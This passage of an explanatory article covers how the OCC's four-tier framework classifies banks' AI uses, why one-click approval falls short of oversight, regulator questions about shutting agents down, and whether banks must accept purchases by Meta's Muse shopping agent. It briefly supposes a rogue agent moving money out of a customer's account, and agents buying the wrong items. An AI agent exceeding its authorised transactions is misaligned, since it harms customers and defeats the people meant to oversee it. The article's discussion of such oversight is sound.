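The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, including the JPMorgan subsidiary that issues Chase cards. The OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026, nine days before the Journal's report, along with a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator.

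Examiners can use the OCC's framework to ask what an AI system may do, how much harm it could cause and who can stop it. The framework has four risk tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out with the OCC's examples.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts at least partly on its own, with serious effects that are hard to reverse | Autonomous payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
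| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions while a person monitors it | AI-assisted loan underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must review, with reversible effects | Document summaries for credit memos, research help |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

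A system's tier depends on what it can do rather than how advanced it is. National Law Review describes an OCC example in which a simple program with permission to start payments could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft documents.

The OCC also warns that clicking "approve" doesn't count as oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). The reviewer needs enough knowledge and information to judge the action, and the power to reject it. The reviewer also needs enough time. A bank employee who had to approve 600 payments in an eight-hour day would have 48 seconds for each and might stop checking them properly.

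A customer who approves every purchase Muse proposes could become just as careless. But the OCC's warning is about oversight inside banks, and it doesn't make the customer's approval legally invalid. Even a hasty approval can be good evidence that the customer authorized the purchase, and Media Drum World points out that tapping yes on a wrong order may make it harder for the customer to dispute the mistake.

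The framework's tiers classify banks' own uses of AI. The Journal's article, in Mint, doesn't explain this when it mentions that "autonomous payment agent[s]" are in the highest tier, so a reader could easily conclude that the OCC had rated Muse a critical risk. JPMorgan's Smart Cash tool, which moves customers' money between accounts, is more likely to belong in the top tier than Muse, which the bank doesn't run.

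According to Crowell & Moring, the framework does distinguish agents that customers bring to a bank from agents that the bank's suppliers provide. The law firm advises banks to work out how to identify customers' agents, limit their transactions and revoke their access. A bank could do much of this with agentic tokens, so the advice doesn't imply that banks should turn agents away.

The framework also creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. An examiner can't issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem, just because the bank departs from the framework. Under standards that took effect on 2 November, the bank must have broken the law or engaged in an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. Agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, which also issue them through national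 banks that the OCC supervises.

### Questions from Washington

The Treasury is asking banks about "frameworks around AI and payments", according to the Journal's unnamed sources. The article doesn't describe the questions, name the banks or report that the Treasury plans a rule.

More is public about the bank regulators' questions, but they mainly concern banks' own use of AI. The Standard's *U.S. bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited sources in June who said regulators were gathering information rather than restricting particular uses. By October the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were asking banks what limits they put on their agents, whether people remained involved in important decisions and how the banks could shut the agents down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount,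 sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times.

The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, reported that regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions on account access by customers' agents. Their approval was not an instruction, and it concerned bank accounts rather than credit cards.

At a Senate hearing in November, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant Treasury secretary, who should be responsible if a rogue agent moved money out of a customer's account. She declined to take a position, citing "a lot of unanswered questions", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a House committee in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build.

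If Congress or regulators applied Bessent's view to shopping agents, Meta might have to pay for some of Muse's mistakes. JPMorgan would then have less reason to fear losses from disputed purchases. But Bessent was speaking about AI companies in general, and his remark doesn't change who pays for such mistakes today.

### How Britain approached Meta

British regulators dealt directly with Meta, the agent's developer. Colin Payne, head of innovation at the Financial Conduct Authority, said that Meta had told the regulator about the launch only in October, and that the test Meta turned down would normally have taken weeks or months to plan, according to Media Drum World, citing WIRED. The test might therefore have delayed the launch, but it could also have produced some of the independent evidence on agents' mistakes that banks lack.

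The Competition and Markets Authority secured a promise of "reasonable skill and care" from Meta, but the same terms include a warning that Muse may give inaccurate answers or fail to complete a task as intended. A customer who received the wrong shoes might therefore have to show that Meta had been careless, not just that Muse had made a mistake. The authority's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said it would act if necessary to protect consumers. Meta's promise doesn't require banks to approve Muse's purchases.

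### Whose money the agent spends

Michael Spelfogel's remark that banks can't stop people from using agents to spend their own money rests on a reasonable principle. People can ask a friend or an assistant to shop for them, and their bank doesn't normally control how they choose what to buy. A customer who understands that an agent may buy the wrong thing could fairly object if the bank refuses to let them take that risk.

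The principle is weaker for credit cards, because JPMorgan first pays for each purchase with its own money. Suppose a customer buys $200 shoes on the first day of a 30-day billing cycle. JPMorgan pays for them within a few days, but under Chase's agreement the bill is due at least 21 days after the cycle ends. The bank may wait about seven weeks for its money, and it earns no interest on the purchase if the customer keeps paying the full balance on time. It also bears the risk that the customer won't pay or will successfully dispute the charge.

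A lender can reasonably refuse purchases that increase those risks. But JPMorgan has already decided how much the customer can borrow, and someone with a $10,000 credit limit is just as able to repay $200 for shoes when Muse buys them. The bank's case for refusing therefore depends on the added risk of fraud, overspending and disputes. That case is strong when an agent has the raw card number, and weaker when the customer has confirmed a $200 limit that the card network enforces.

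Freedom to use an agent also doesn't entitle anyone to credit from a particular bank. As long as other issuers' cards work with agents, a dissatisfied Chase customer can switch. The case for a legal right would be stronger if every large issuer refused agents, or if issuers rejected even those that had proved their identity and the customer's instructions. A more modest rule could require issuers to tell customers which agents they decline and why, so that customers could choose a card before a purchase failed.
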